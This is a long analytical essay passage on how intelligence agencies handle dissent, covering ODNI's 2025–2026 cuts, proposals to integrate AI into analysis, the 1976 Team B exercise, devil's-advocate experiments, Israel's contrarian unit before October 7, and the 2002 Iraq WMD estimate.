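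Two of the bodies it closed had some connection to dissent. The External Research Council, created in late 2024, brought in outside advisers, whom ODNI described as politically appointed partisans. The Strategic Futures Group wrote *Global Trends*, a public forecast published about every four years. ODNI said the group had neglected its purpose and that the draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards to promote a political agenda.

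Critics saw the elimination of the Global Trends report as censorship. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* says former officials told the New York Times that parts of the draft, particularly on climate change, had become an obstacle to the administration's agenda. *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column by the former CIA officer Paul Pillar reposted on QOSHE, points out that earlier editions had raised the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. A group that looks fifteen to twenty years ahead exists to raise possibilities that busier offices don't, even if that is less impressive than forecasting an event.

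ODNI's charge rests on a review by Gabbard's own team. An independent review of the draft against the published standards could have tested the charge. Even if it is right, it may be a reason to correct the report rather than abolish the group that wrote it. The savings also don't show whether closing the two bodies was justified, because the fact sheet gives no figure for either. It gives figures for four other closures and reductions, which total about $86 million of the $700 million.

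The fact sheet also called ODNI's centers on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats redundant because the National Intelligence Council already monitored those subjects. Landau attacked this kind of reasoning. The overlap might have been wasteful if the centers and the council read the same reports and reached the same conclusions, but the fact sheet gives no evidence of how often they disagreed. The argument also depended on the council remaining strong enough to do the work.

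### What has happened since

The council lost much of its staff within a year. Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no national security experience, acting director and told him to shrink the office. Lillis, Cohen and Holmes (2026), in *Trump’s acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*, report that Pulte fired six political appointees and returned 45 career officials to their home agencies. A source told CBS News that the people removed had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026).

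That is hard to reconcile with the losses at the council. About 20 of its people left or lost their posts, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. By July ODNI had little more than half of the roughly 2,000 employees it had in January 2025. The Record reports that Pulte announced a further 30 percent cut just before the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director, 51 to 47.

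Clayton took office on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), and has reversed part of this. Interfax's *NYT сообщила о реформах в Нацразведке США для восстановления традиционных функций*, relaying the New York Times in October, says he has revived analysis and coordination between agencies and resumed briefings to Congress. NBC News, as quoted in Lynch's *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (2026), reported on 6 November that he was asking some former staff to return, mainly officers whom ODNI had sent back to their own agencies. The number who have agreed is not public, and there is no public sign that the Strategic Futures Group or the External Research Council has reopened.

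MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Clayton also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force and has been acting national cyber director since November. The official legally responsible for protecting differences in analytic judgment therefore also helps coordinate government policy on AI.

The competing agencies still exist after the cuts. An officer who returns to the CIA can still write for it, although the State Department's intelligence bureau had its own layoffs. But ODNI lost many of the people who put the agencies' judgments side by side in one document and record who disagrees. With fewer of them, a president could receive several papers with no explanation of why they differ, or hear only from the agency with the best access to him.

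### The case for integrating with AI

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, has published two calls to rework intelligence around AI. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) argues that the traditional sequence of collecting, processing, analyzing and distributing is too slow for the volume of incoming data. It proposes that teams of officers and AI systems do all four at once, working from unified data. AI would begin with routine processing, then help to develop hypotheses, and eventually monitor events and devise strategies with the officers. Schlickenmaier's *Software-Defined Intelligence* proposes six forms of software-based tradecraft and warns that without change the agencies could become obsolete before they notice. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* likewise argues that using AI to speed up the old sequence preserves a structure designed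 for a time when information was scarce.

The 9/11 chain is strong evidence for their side. A system that checked each new name against every agency's records could have linked Nawaf to Hazmi and Hazmi to his visa in January 2000, without anyone having to ask. Ordinary database software could have done much of this, and AI would have helped with variant spellings and the number of names. But the analyst in New York stayed silent because he thought the rules required it. Software would have followed whatever access rules the CIA gave it, so the agencies would have had to change those rules too.

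Integration would have helped Israel much less in 1973, because military intelligence had seen the troops on the canal and misread their purpose. A model trained on earlier Egyptian exercises, all of which had ended without an attack, could easily have made the same mistake.

Grunspan and colleagues propose a network of independent teams with varied skills that make their own decisions, rather than a single central judge. But the teams would share data and AI systems, and those systems would also control which insights reach which team. They count it as a benefit that integrated data "reduces fragmentation and redundancy," but do not discuss what should happen when two teams disagree. They also expect AI to "synthesize new data to fill gaps." Unless the system permanently labels such data, another team could mistake it for a report from the field.

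CIA deputy director Ellis has said that the agency's analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-assisted findings, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. One question the article lists as still open is how to tell a machine's synthesis from a human judgment.

### Evidence and conclusions

Most of the benefit of integration comes from sharing evidence, such as an intercept, a photograph or a visa record, which each agency can still judge for itself. Sharing conclusions too early causes most of the danger to dissent, because an agency that receives a judgment such as "exercise, war improbable" has less to work with, especially without the underlying reports.

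The boundary between evidence and judgment isn't always clear. The NSA's older intercepts suggested that Nawaf's surname might be al-Hazmi, but matching the names was itself a judgment. Suppose software had made the match and replaced "Nawaf" with the full name in every agency's files. The State Department would have found the visa if the match was right, but if it was wrong, every agency would have searched for the wrong man and none could have seen why. If the software had stored the original intercept and the proposed match as separate entries, the State Department could have run the same search, and a skeptical analyst could have rejected the match.

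Fusing data early makes this more important. In 2018 Weinbaum and Shanahan argued for combining sources as close as possible to the point of collection, so that analysts would spend less time struggling with separate systems. That would save a good deal of labor, but software would also make more of the small judgments, such as whether two names belong to the same person, before any agency's analysts see the material.

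Agencies eventually need to exchange conclusions, because each may have noticed something the others missed. Responsible Statecraft points out that coordination is a sound way to remove factual errors but a poor way to overcome a bias the participants share. An agency can have its factual errors corrected with less risk from shared bias if it records its own estimate before it sees anyone else's. It can still change its mind afterwards, and the reader can see what changed it.

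## Commissioned rivals: Team B and the devil's advocate

When its intelligence agencies agree too easily, a government can have someone challenge their conclusions. It can ask outsiders to judge the same files, or order one of its own offices to argue against the others. The United States tried the first method in 1976, in the exercise now known as Team B. Israel's military intelligence adopted the second after the intelligence failure of 1973 and was still using it when Hamas attacked in 2023.

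### How the 1976 exercise came about

In the 1970s the US agencies regularly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on the Soviet Union's nuclear-armed missiles, bombers and submarines. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, believed these estimates understated Soviet progress. The fullest official review of what followed is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). In August 1975 the board's chairman, George Anderson, asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis." William Colby, then head of the CIA, replied with every agency chief's backing that the board should first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby. Bush agreed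 to the request, although his top analysts argued against it, according to the Fandom wiki article *Team B*.

By June, Bush and the board had settled the ground rules. Three panels of outsiders would study the data available to the agencies' analysts to see whether it could support different conclusions. One panel would examine Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft, another the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. The opposing "Team A" was the group of analysts from several agencies who had already started that year's NIE, which covered far more than the panels' three questions.

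Members of the advisory board helped choose the panelists. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives, the one that gave the exercise its reputation. The CIA memorandum *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and the retired general Daniel Graham among those present on 18 August. It also records that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran of US nuclear policy, who later joined as an adviser.

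The panel was open about its slant. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), since declassified by the CIA, explained that the organizers had deliberately picked people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates allowed. Members had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was not enough.

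The two sides drafted separately and then met formally three times. The Senate committee found real give-and-take on the technical questions and judged that the air-defense and accuracy panels had clearly helped. The two sides moved little on objectives. The agencies had also sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

*Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates the objectives panel's report to 1 December 1976 and the NIE to 21 December. Five days later, the New York Times published the claim that the challenge had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees," which the committee called incorrect.

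In separate views attached to the committee's review, Senator Malcolm Wallop, who sympathized with Pipes's panel, described a smaller change. He wrote that the 1976 estimate mentioned that Soviet planners thought in terms of winning a war, but that it still measured both sides' forces by the standards of mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will attack because each could destroy the other in return. Even that shift may owe little to the panel, which acknowledged that the estimates had become more realistic over the previous two years.

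### The same files with different assumptions

Accuracy is a physical property of a missile, which analysts express as the radius of the circle within which half the warheads will land. It mattered because only accurate warheads could destroy American missiles in their concrete silos. Two groups can disagree about the radius, but they agree on what they are measuring, and further missile tests may show which group's estimate was closer.

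Intent is harder to settle. Pipes's panel had the same photographs and intercepts as the agencies, and it objected mainly to the assumptions the agencies used to interpret them. It accused the NIEs of "mirror-imaging," or expecting Soviet leaders to behave as American leaders would. Many American strategists regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimates assumed Soviet leaders did too. The panel gave more weight to Soviet military writing and concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win such a war.

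Each side could fit the same facts to its own assumption. The Soviet Union was building shelters and training civilians to evacuate cities. The estimators thought shelters could not prevent mass casualties, so the program had little strategic importance. The panel thought the shelters showed that Soviet leaders meant to survive a nuclear war. The agencies had also recently learned that the Soviet military budget for 1970 was about twice what they had estimated. The panel took this as proof that the armed forces had priority over other uses of the country's wealth. The CIA pointed out that the count of weapons had not changed, so Soviet factories must be less efficient than it had thought.

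A commissioned rival can expose an assumption that the regular analysts no longer notice, but Team B's darker view of Soviet intentions already had advocates inside the agencies. Senator Gary Hart, a critic of the exercise, noted that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department, and that every participating department could dissent. Senator Malcolm Wallop replied that the estimates had long confined such dissents to "little footnotes." Team B gave the minority view a long, connected argument and a much larger audience.

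The organizers chose Team B's members for their somber view, so the members would probably have reached a somber conclusion from almost any plausible data. Their conclusion was therefore very weak evidence about the Soviet Union, and only their arguments could be informative. Averaging their view with the agencies' would not have helped much either. The earlier formulas for combining judges' estimates assume that each judge's errors average zero, but a panel selected for its leaning will tend to err on one side.

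The Senate committee concluded that the panel's composition had predetermined the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed. He wrote that the panel was meant to find out why past estimates had been misleading, and that it was reasonable to ask people who had doubted them. He compared the panel to a hypothetical one in 1962 of skeptics of the "missile gap," a supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

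That is a good defense of hiring an advocate. A court benefits from hearing a lawyer whose side everyone knows, but it also hears one from the other side. The board commissioned no panel of people who thought the NIEs too alarming, so the agencies had to fill that role, even though their own analysts held a wide range of views. The committee wanted future panels to be broadly representative, but such a panel might have repeated the range of opinion already in the agencies. Two panels with opposite leanings would have been a better test.

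### What later evidence showed

The Senate committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He was right, and the panel made several claims specific enough to check.

Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Cahn, a critic of the exercise who worked on arms control in government, later put the actual number in 1984 at 235. Production did not reach about 500 until the 1990s. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had promised in 1979, during arms control talks, to build no more than 30 a year. Team B had argued that agreements would constrain Soviet forces only where doing so did not interfere with Soviet military and political goals.

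The panel also warned that the Soviet Union could add a third stage to its SS-20, a mobile missile aimed mainly at Europe and China, so that it could reach America. Engineers in the agencies agreed that this was feasible. No such conversion is known to have happened, and the Soviet Union destroyed its SS-20s under a 1987 treaty.

The panel's reasoning about submarines was weaker than its conclusion. The NIE held that the Soviet navy had little prospect of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. The panel replied that the Soviet Union had spent so much on detection methods other than sound that the absence of a deployed system was "difficult to understand." It suggested that some systems might already be in service, unseen. A claim that treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment is very hard to refute. But the panel formally concluded only that the chance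 of Soviet success was not zero and that neutral scientists should review the evidence, which was sensible. No Soviet system that could reliably find those submarines ever came to light.

Its economic forecast was more clearly wrong. The panel described Soviet output as "large and expanding," saw no sign that civilian needs would restrain strategic forces, and predicted that the buildup would continue. In 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed markedly since 1976, about the time of the panel's forecast, and that weapons purchases had been almost flat.

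Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, judged that virtually all of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong. His judgment is fair to the panel's claims about weapons but too harsh on its criticism of mirror-imaging. In the early 1990s, John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon. Their 1995 study, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, described a military that had planned seriously for fighting a nuclear war. It also concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far the leadership was deterred. The panel was right that Soviet doctrine differed from American doctrine, but it overestimated how dangerous that made Soviet leaders.

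The accuracy panel's record complicates the Senate committee's praise. Pipes's panel cited the accuracy panel's work as evidence that the NIEs had underestimated improvements in Soviet missile accuracy. In 1985 National Journal reported that the CIA had lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles, and now thought it too inaccurate for a first strike. A courteous exchange between experts may thus have left the estimate too high for some years, though new measurements could correct this kind of error.

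Defenders of Team B tend to cite its influence. Moynihan wrote in 1978 that its view had gone "from heresy to respectability." Pipes made a similar case in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years after the exercise. He observed that a senior official could now say in public, without attracting much attention, that the United States should prepare to prevail in a nuclear war. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), a reprint by a think tank that favors strong nuclear forces, credits the report with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat.

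Critics, too, believe Team B was influential, and this worries them. In *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment*, Cahn and the historian John Prados asked whether the outsiders had contributed to the American military buildup of the 1980s. Many other factors encouraged the buildup, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the panel's effect is hard to isolate. But acceptance in Washington is not evidence that the panel was right, and the later record of Soviet spending and production mostly supports the critics.

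### Experiments on assigned dissent

A single historical episode cannot show what would have happened without the rival, but psychologists have compared groups with and without one. In a typical experiment, some people receive only an expert's recommendation, while others also hear from a devil's advocate, who is assigned to attack the recommendation regardless of their own opinion of it.

Charles Schwenk combined such studies statistically in a 1990 meta-analysis. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report, he found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those without. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe a similar benefit for groups. They found that past research also supported dialectical inquiry, in which the critic goes further and builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Team B's report on objectives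 took a similar approach.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a role-played dissenter with one who appeared to mean it. Varol (2018), in a popular account of this research, reports little difference in original thinking between groups with an appointed devil's advocate and groups with no dissenter. Only genuine dissent increased the number and quality of the solutions people proposed.

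Both findings can be true. Schwenk's subjects mostly had to judge a recommendation they were given, and an appointed critic can point out its flaws. Nemeth and her colleagues looked at the new solutions people thought of, and listeners may have less reason to rethink a problem if they know the speaker is disagreeing only because it is their job.

Other experiments suggest that assigned dissent works best when group members already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), three-person groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation, the tendency to keep backing a losing course, fell when a group had a devil's advocate and its members had also started with different preferences.

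*Uncovering hidden profiles* tested groups in which each member held only part of the evidence, much like the three agencies in the factory example. Groups with a devil's advocate chose better than groups that simply talked, but had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Real dissent can also help bring out evidence. In *The dissemination of critical unshared information*, groups with a dissenting minority paid more attention to facts that only some members knew, and made the best decisions when every member favored a different option.

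The experiments involve small groups that meet a critic for a short exercise. None shows how people respond after hearing from the same official skeptic every week for years.

### Israel's devil's advocate

An Israeli unit commonly known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is the case," has the job of contradicting other branches' assessments. Al Majalla reports that the unit sees the same intelligence as the research branch it argues against, that its assessments have rarely proved correct, and that senior officials had effectively stopped listening to it.

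An office ordered to contradict every assessment will usually be wrong if the analysts it opposes are competent. Suppose the research branch makes 100 assessments and 5 are mistaken. A unit that contradicts all 100 is right 5 times, but the fact that it objects does not help the reader identify those 5. A sincere dissenter who objects only when persuaded might challenge 8 assessments, including 4 of the mistaken ones. Half of these objections would be correct, so the reader would have good reason to investigate each. Readers can judge a routine contradictor's objections only by the arguments behind them, and the same would be true of an AI system told to play the skeptic.

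In September 2023 the unit's head warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, relaying a Channel 12 report, describes his written notes of 21 and 26 September. He also made the argument in person at an annual strategy session on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. By his account, the notes went to all decision-makers in the army and the government.

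The account comes from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in appearing to have been right. The notes would show what he wrote, but not who read them or took them seriously. As he described it, the warning also concerned Hamas's motives. It did not predict the mass invasion of 7 October, and it cited no new report of preparations.

Others had such reports. Lookouts on the Gaza border saw Hamas practicing attacks on tanks and trying to disable cameras, according to Lawfare. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence service, emailed senior intelligence officers to warn that Hamas's plan was no longer only on paper. Researchers at IDA, an institute that works for the US government, quote the email. A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

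The sergeant had evidence but lacked the devil's advocate's access to top leaders, and the devil's advocate had no separate evidence. The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures* says that staff circulated single reports without context, which made the reports unpersuasive. A former head of the devil's-advocate unit holds that strategic warning has to rest on all-source analysis. The unit could have provided that analysis by combining the sergeant's material with its own theory of Hamas's motives, but the published accounts give no sign that anyone did so before the attack.

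The military's own inquiries support part of this explanation. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists a lack of critical internal review among the findings released that February. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* quotes an expert committee's later conclusion that units already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack. This suggests a failure of interpretation, which a devil's advocate is supposed to prevent. The published findings do not establish why the unit's notes had so little effect, and the military was largely examining itself. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that on the attack's third anniversary the country was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry.

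The reserve general Roni Numa led another probe, into Jericho Wall, the Hamas invasion plan that Israel had held for years. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* reports that he was shocked that some in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture. Where analysts relied on such transcripts, a devil's advocate reading the same files would also have missed the tone and allusions.

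The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people inside military intelligence had warned of war in 1973 and their chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. If so, the unit was arguing with people who already agreed with one another, the conditions in which the experiments suggest an appointed critic is least likely to succeed. Its orders added to the problem, because readers could not easily tell whether its head believed a warning or had written it only because he was obliged to. If the unit had been allowed to endorse assessments it agreed with, readers could have seen the difference, and a warning from an office that had approved the last twenty assessments would have been harder to dismiss.

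## The 2002 Iraq estimate: where dissent worked and where it failed

In 2001, the US Energy Department contradicted the CIA without being ordered to. Its centrifuge experts studied aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to import and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, not a nuclear program. The experts were right, and the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons recorded their dissent. In the same estimate, the agencies falsely stated that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, and no agency dissented.

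The agencies wrote the estimate in a few weeks, while Congress was preparing to vote on a war. The Senate Intelligence Committee published a long review of it in July 2004. The WMD Commission, a presidential panel with access to all the documents the agencies had used, drew on that review in its *Case Study* (2005). It also compared the agencies' claims with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion.

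| Claim in the estimate | Who dissented | Main evidence | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program (moderate confidence) | State | The tubes; attempts to buy magnets and machine tools; regrouped scientists | Iraq ended the program in 1991 |
| The tubes were for uranium centrifuges | Energy, State | Alloy, dimensions, tolerances, price | They were most likely for 81 mm rockets |
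| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them (high confidence) | Nobody | Almost 100 reports from one man; one each from three others | Iraq destroyed its weapons soon after the 1991 war; no mobile plants |
| Iraq had chemical weapons, probably 100 to 500 tons, and was making more (high confidence) | Nobody | Satellite images of trucks; gaps in Iraq's accounts | Iraq destroyed its hidden stock in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
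| Iraq's small drones were probably for spreading biological agents | Air Force | Older Iraqi projects; one human report | They were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Iraq had missiles that broke the UN's 150 km range limit | Nobody | Technical collection from outside Iraq | True |

Every dissent in the table was closer to the truth than the majority view. The agencies were more confident about biological and chemical weapons, where they agreed, than about the nuclear program, where they did not. A reader who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have put the most trust in some of the worst claims. The missile claim shows that agreement was not always misleading, but sensors outside Iraq could measure a missile's range, while they could not reveal what Saddam Hussein had decided to do with his biological weapons.

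### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was seeking tubes of a strong, light aluminum alloy called 7075-T6. They obtained samples after officials abroad seized a shipment. Each tube was 81 millimeters across and about 900 millimeters long, with a wall about 3.3 millimeters thick.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas inside a cylinder called a rotor. The heavier atoms drift toward the wall, and the lighter ones, which a bomb needs, collect nearer the middle. One machine separates very little, so a weapons program needs thousands. The rotor has to be strong because at 90,000 revolutions a minute, the surface of an 81 mm tube would move at about 380 meters a second. An artillery rocket also needs a strong, light tube to contain the burning propellant.

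The CIA thought that Iraq was asking for a better alloy and tighter tolerances (smaller allowed deviations from the specified dimensions) than a rocket could need, and paying too much for the tubes. It also thought the tubes resembled those in two old centrifuge designs, one by Jesse Beams and one by Gernot Zippe. They weren't ideal for either design, but Iraq had built aluminum rotors before without much foreign help, and the CIA expected it to build what it could.

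The Energy Department considered the tubes too narrow and their walls too thick for centrifuges. Before the 1991 war, German engineers had helped Iraq build a centrifuge with a carbon-fiber rotor, which had four to five times the separating capacity of a machine made from these tubes. The department expected Iraq to return to that design. With the tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run that many. An army that fires rockets in salvos could easily use that many tubes.

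The argument from the tubes' tight tolerances was also weak. The tolerances seemed tighter than a rocket needed, but they were looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges. Iraq would also have had to modify the tubes substantially to make rotors, which made little sense if it had paid for precise dimensions. The price was unremarkable too. The estimate cited up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances.

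Iraq already had a rocket, the Nasser 81, that used tubes of the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness, and had declared this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, in 1996. Iraqi engineers had copied the rocket from the Medusa, an Italian air-to-ground rocket.

The CIA missed the match partly because it relied on the wrong experts. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the recognized authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings, which made CIA analysts more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser's dimensions. The Energy Department had published them in an August 2001 report, but the analysts said they never received it and had no access to the IAEA's information. The WMD Commission agreed with the Senate committee that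 this was a serious lapse. It was partly a failure to share evidence, like the one that helped two hijackers go unnoticed before September 2001.

A CIA officer proposed obtaining the Medusa's specifications and comparing them with the tubes. The CIA rejected the proposal in early September 2002 because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. In January 2003 contractors tested some tubes by spinning them, and the first results suggested that the tubes were too weak for centrifuges. The CIA questioned the method, and the contractors issued a correction that supported the CIA's view. The Energy Department did not accept the correction.

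By then analysts could make almost any evidence fit the case for a nuclear program. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army center called this a cover story and treated the correct explanation as further evidence of the program. Team B had reasoned in much the same way about submarine detectors that nobody could find.

The rocket explanation left some puzzles. Just before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while still trying to import tubes made to the strict specifications. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucracy and engineers' fear of a demanding boss. Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminum shafts 120 mm across, a better size for centrifuges, and was using them to help make rockets.

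The NSA and the agency that interprets satellite imagery sided with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency at the meeting to coordinate the estimate. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) sided with Energy. That made four agencies against two, but this count is a poor guide to the number of independent technical judgments. The specialties of the NSA and the imagery agency had little bearing on how a metal tube behaves in a centrifuge. INR explicitly relied on Energy's experts, so the two dissents were closer to one technical judgment than two.

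### Agreeing for different reasons

The Energy Department rejected the main evidence for a nuclear program but accepted that Iraq was rebuilding one. It cited attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Only INR disputed that Iraq was rebuilding its program, though it allowed for a limited effort.

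Most agencies thought the aluminum tubes were compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and they gave little weight to the reports from Africa. The Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets but gave weight to the African reports. A reader who agreed with Energy about the tubes and with the majority about Africa would have had only thin evidence left, such as magnets that were probably for missiles. But if that reader had just counted the agencies' conclusions, only one would have opposed the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

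The uranium reports came from forged documents. One of them described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," which was a Friday. INR warned the other agencies in October 2002 that it doubted the documents, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. The IAEA recognized them as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them.

Energy may have had more than technical reasons for its position. Its analyst at the coordination meetings denied that anyone had applied pressure, but he told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting." The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered any assessment, but an agency could still anticipate what would be awkward to say. It may find it easier to dissent about the tubes than to reject a conclusion that could decide whether there is a war.

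### The Air Force and the drones

The majority's case about drones was a chain of inferences. Before 1991, Iraq had tried to turn a MiG-21 fighter into a pilotless aircraft for biological weapons. Analysts judged that a later project, using a jet trainer called the L-29, continued this work. When the L-29 project ran into problems, they inferred that Iraq's new small drones had replaced it for the same purpose. Each step was plausible, but only one report from a human source said that the small drones were for chemical or biological weapons.

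The Air Force, which operates drones itself, agreed that Iraq's drones could carry chemical or biological agents but thought their small size meant they were primarily for reconnaissance. Iraq was also trying to buy reconnaissance equipment for them. CIA analysts had discussed other uses for the drones in 2001 but left those uses out of the estimate because its subject was weapons of mass destruction. A reader could easily have thought the agencies had considered and rejected them.

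The estimate also contained a warning that Iraq might use the drones against the United States, because an Iraqi purchasing agent had ordered software with maps of the country. The agent said he had not meant to buy the maps. A CIA analyst at first thought he was lying, because the seller's website did not offer the software alongside the autopilots he wanted. The analyst then found that an earlier version of the site matched the agent's description.

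Several CIA analysts wanted to soften the phrase "strongly suggests" as agency heads met to approve the text. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, heard their concerns only after the meeting, and he left the wording alone because the agencies had finished coordinating it and nobody had confirmed the new information. President Bush used the claim in a speech on 7 October. In a separate estimate approved that November, the Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency joined the Air Force, until then the only dissenter, in doubting that the order showed any intent to attack.

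### One source for biological weapons

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum. German intelligence questioned him but would not give American intelligence direct access, saying that he refused to speak to Americans. It passed summaries to the Defense Intelligence Agency's human-intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The reports described mobile factories for biological weapons and an alleged accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers.

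The Defense service saw itself as a conduit and did not try to check whether Curveball was truthful. It left that to the analysts, who could tell whether his story was consistent and technically feasible but not whether he had been where he claimed. His story was feasible and fit what they already believed.

Three other sources had supplied one report each on mobile plants. The Defense service had declared one of these sources a fabricator in May 2002, but it did not recall his report, and analysts began using it again in July. The estimate still attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources." This was much like circular reporting, in which one report reaches readers by several routes and they count it as several confirmations.

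Warnings about Curveball came before the estimate. In May 2000 an American defense official met him briefly for a medical check on whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The official found him hung over, and fluent in English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he didn't speak it. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used, but analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to deceive the satellites. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his reporting was true.

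The CIA shared concerns about how hard the source was to handle with its own weapons analysts, but not with analysts at other agencies. INR had the right to dissent, but its formally separate judgment depended on a source whose problems the CIA knew more about, so it lacked some of the best reasons for dissenting.

CIA officers disagreed about Curveball's reliability. The head of the division that dealt with the foreign service said that one of the service's representatives told him over lunch, in late September or early October 2002, that Curveball might be a fabricator but that the service would deny this in public. On 19 December, a senior officer from the division argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. The CIA's analyst for Iraqi biological weapons insisted that Curveball's reporting was detailed and accurate. An aide to Deputy Director John McLaughlin deferred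 to the analyst and played down the doubts in his written summary.

A division within an agency, unlike the agency itself, has no right to record its dissent in an estimate. It has to persuade one superior after another, as Lieutenant Siman-Tov had to in Israel. The division head says he warned McLaughlin and Tenet before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN in February 2003. Neither remembers being warned. The WMD Commission could not determine exactly what each had heard, but it found that the criticism became milder when it was put in writing and as it moved up the agency.

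The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and travel records had already shown he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The agency recalled his reports that May.

### The error that INR shared

INR did not dissent on biological or chemical stocks. It had been right about the tubes, where it could draw on Energy's centrifuge experts, but no other agency offered an alternative view of the stocks. The bureau's record beyond this estimate is mixed. All the agencies knew that Saddam had hidden weapons before, and they had underestimated his programs in 1991. In twelve years, none of them produced a paper on the possibility that he had destroyed his stocks.

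The claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons depended mainly on satellite images of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used this distinctive type of truck to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. From March 2002 analysts saw more of these trucks and concluded that Iraq had deployed chemical weapons with its forces, and must therefore have resumed production. But such tankers can also be used to carry water or fight fires, and imagery analysts later concluded that one of the most suspicious depots had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

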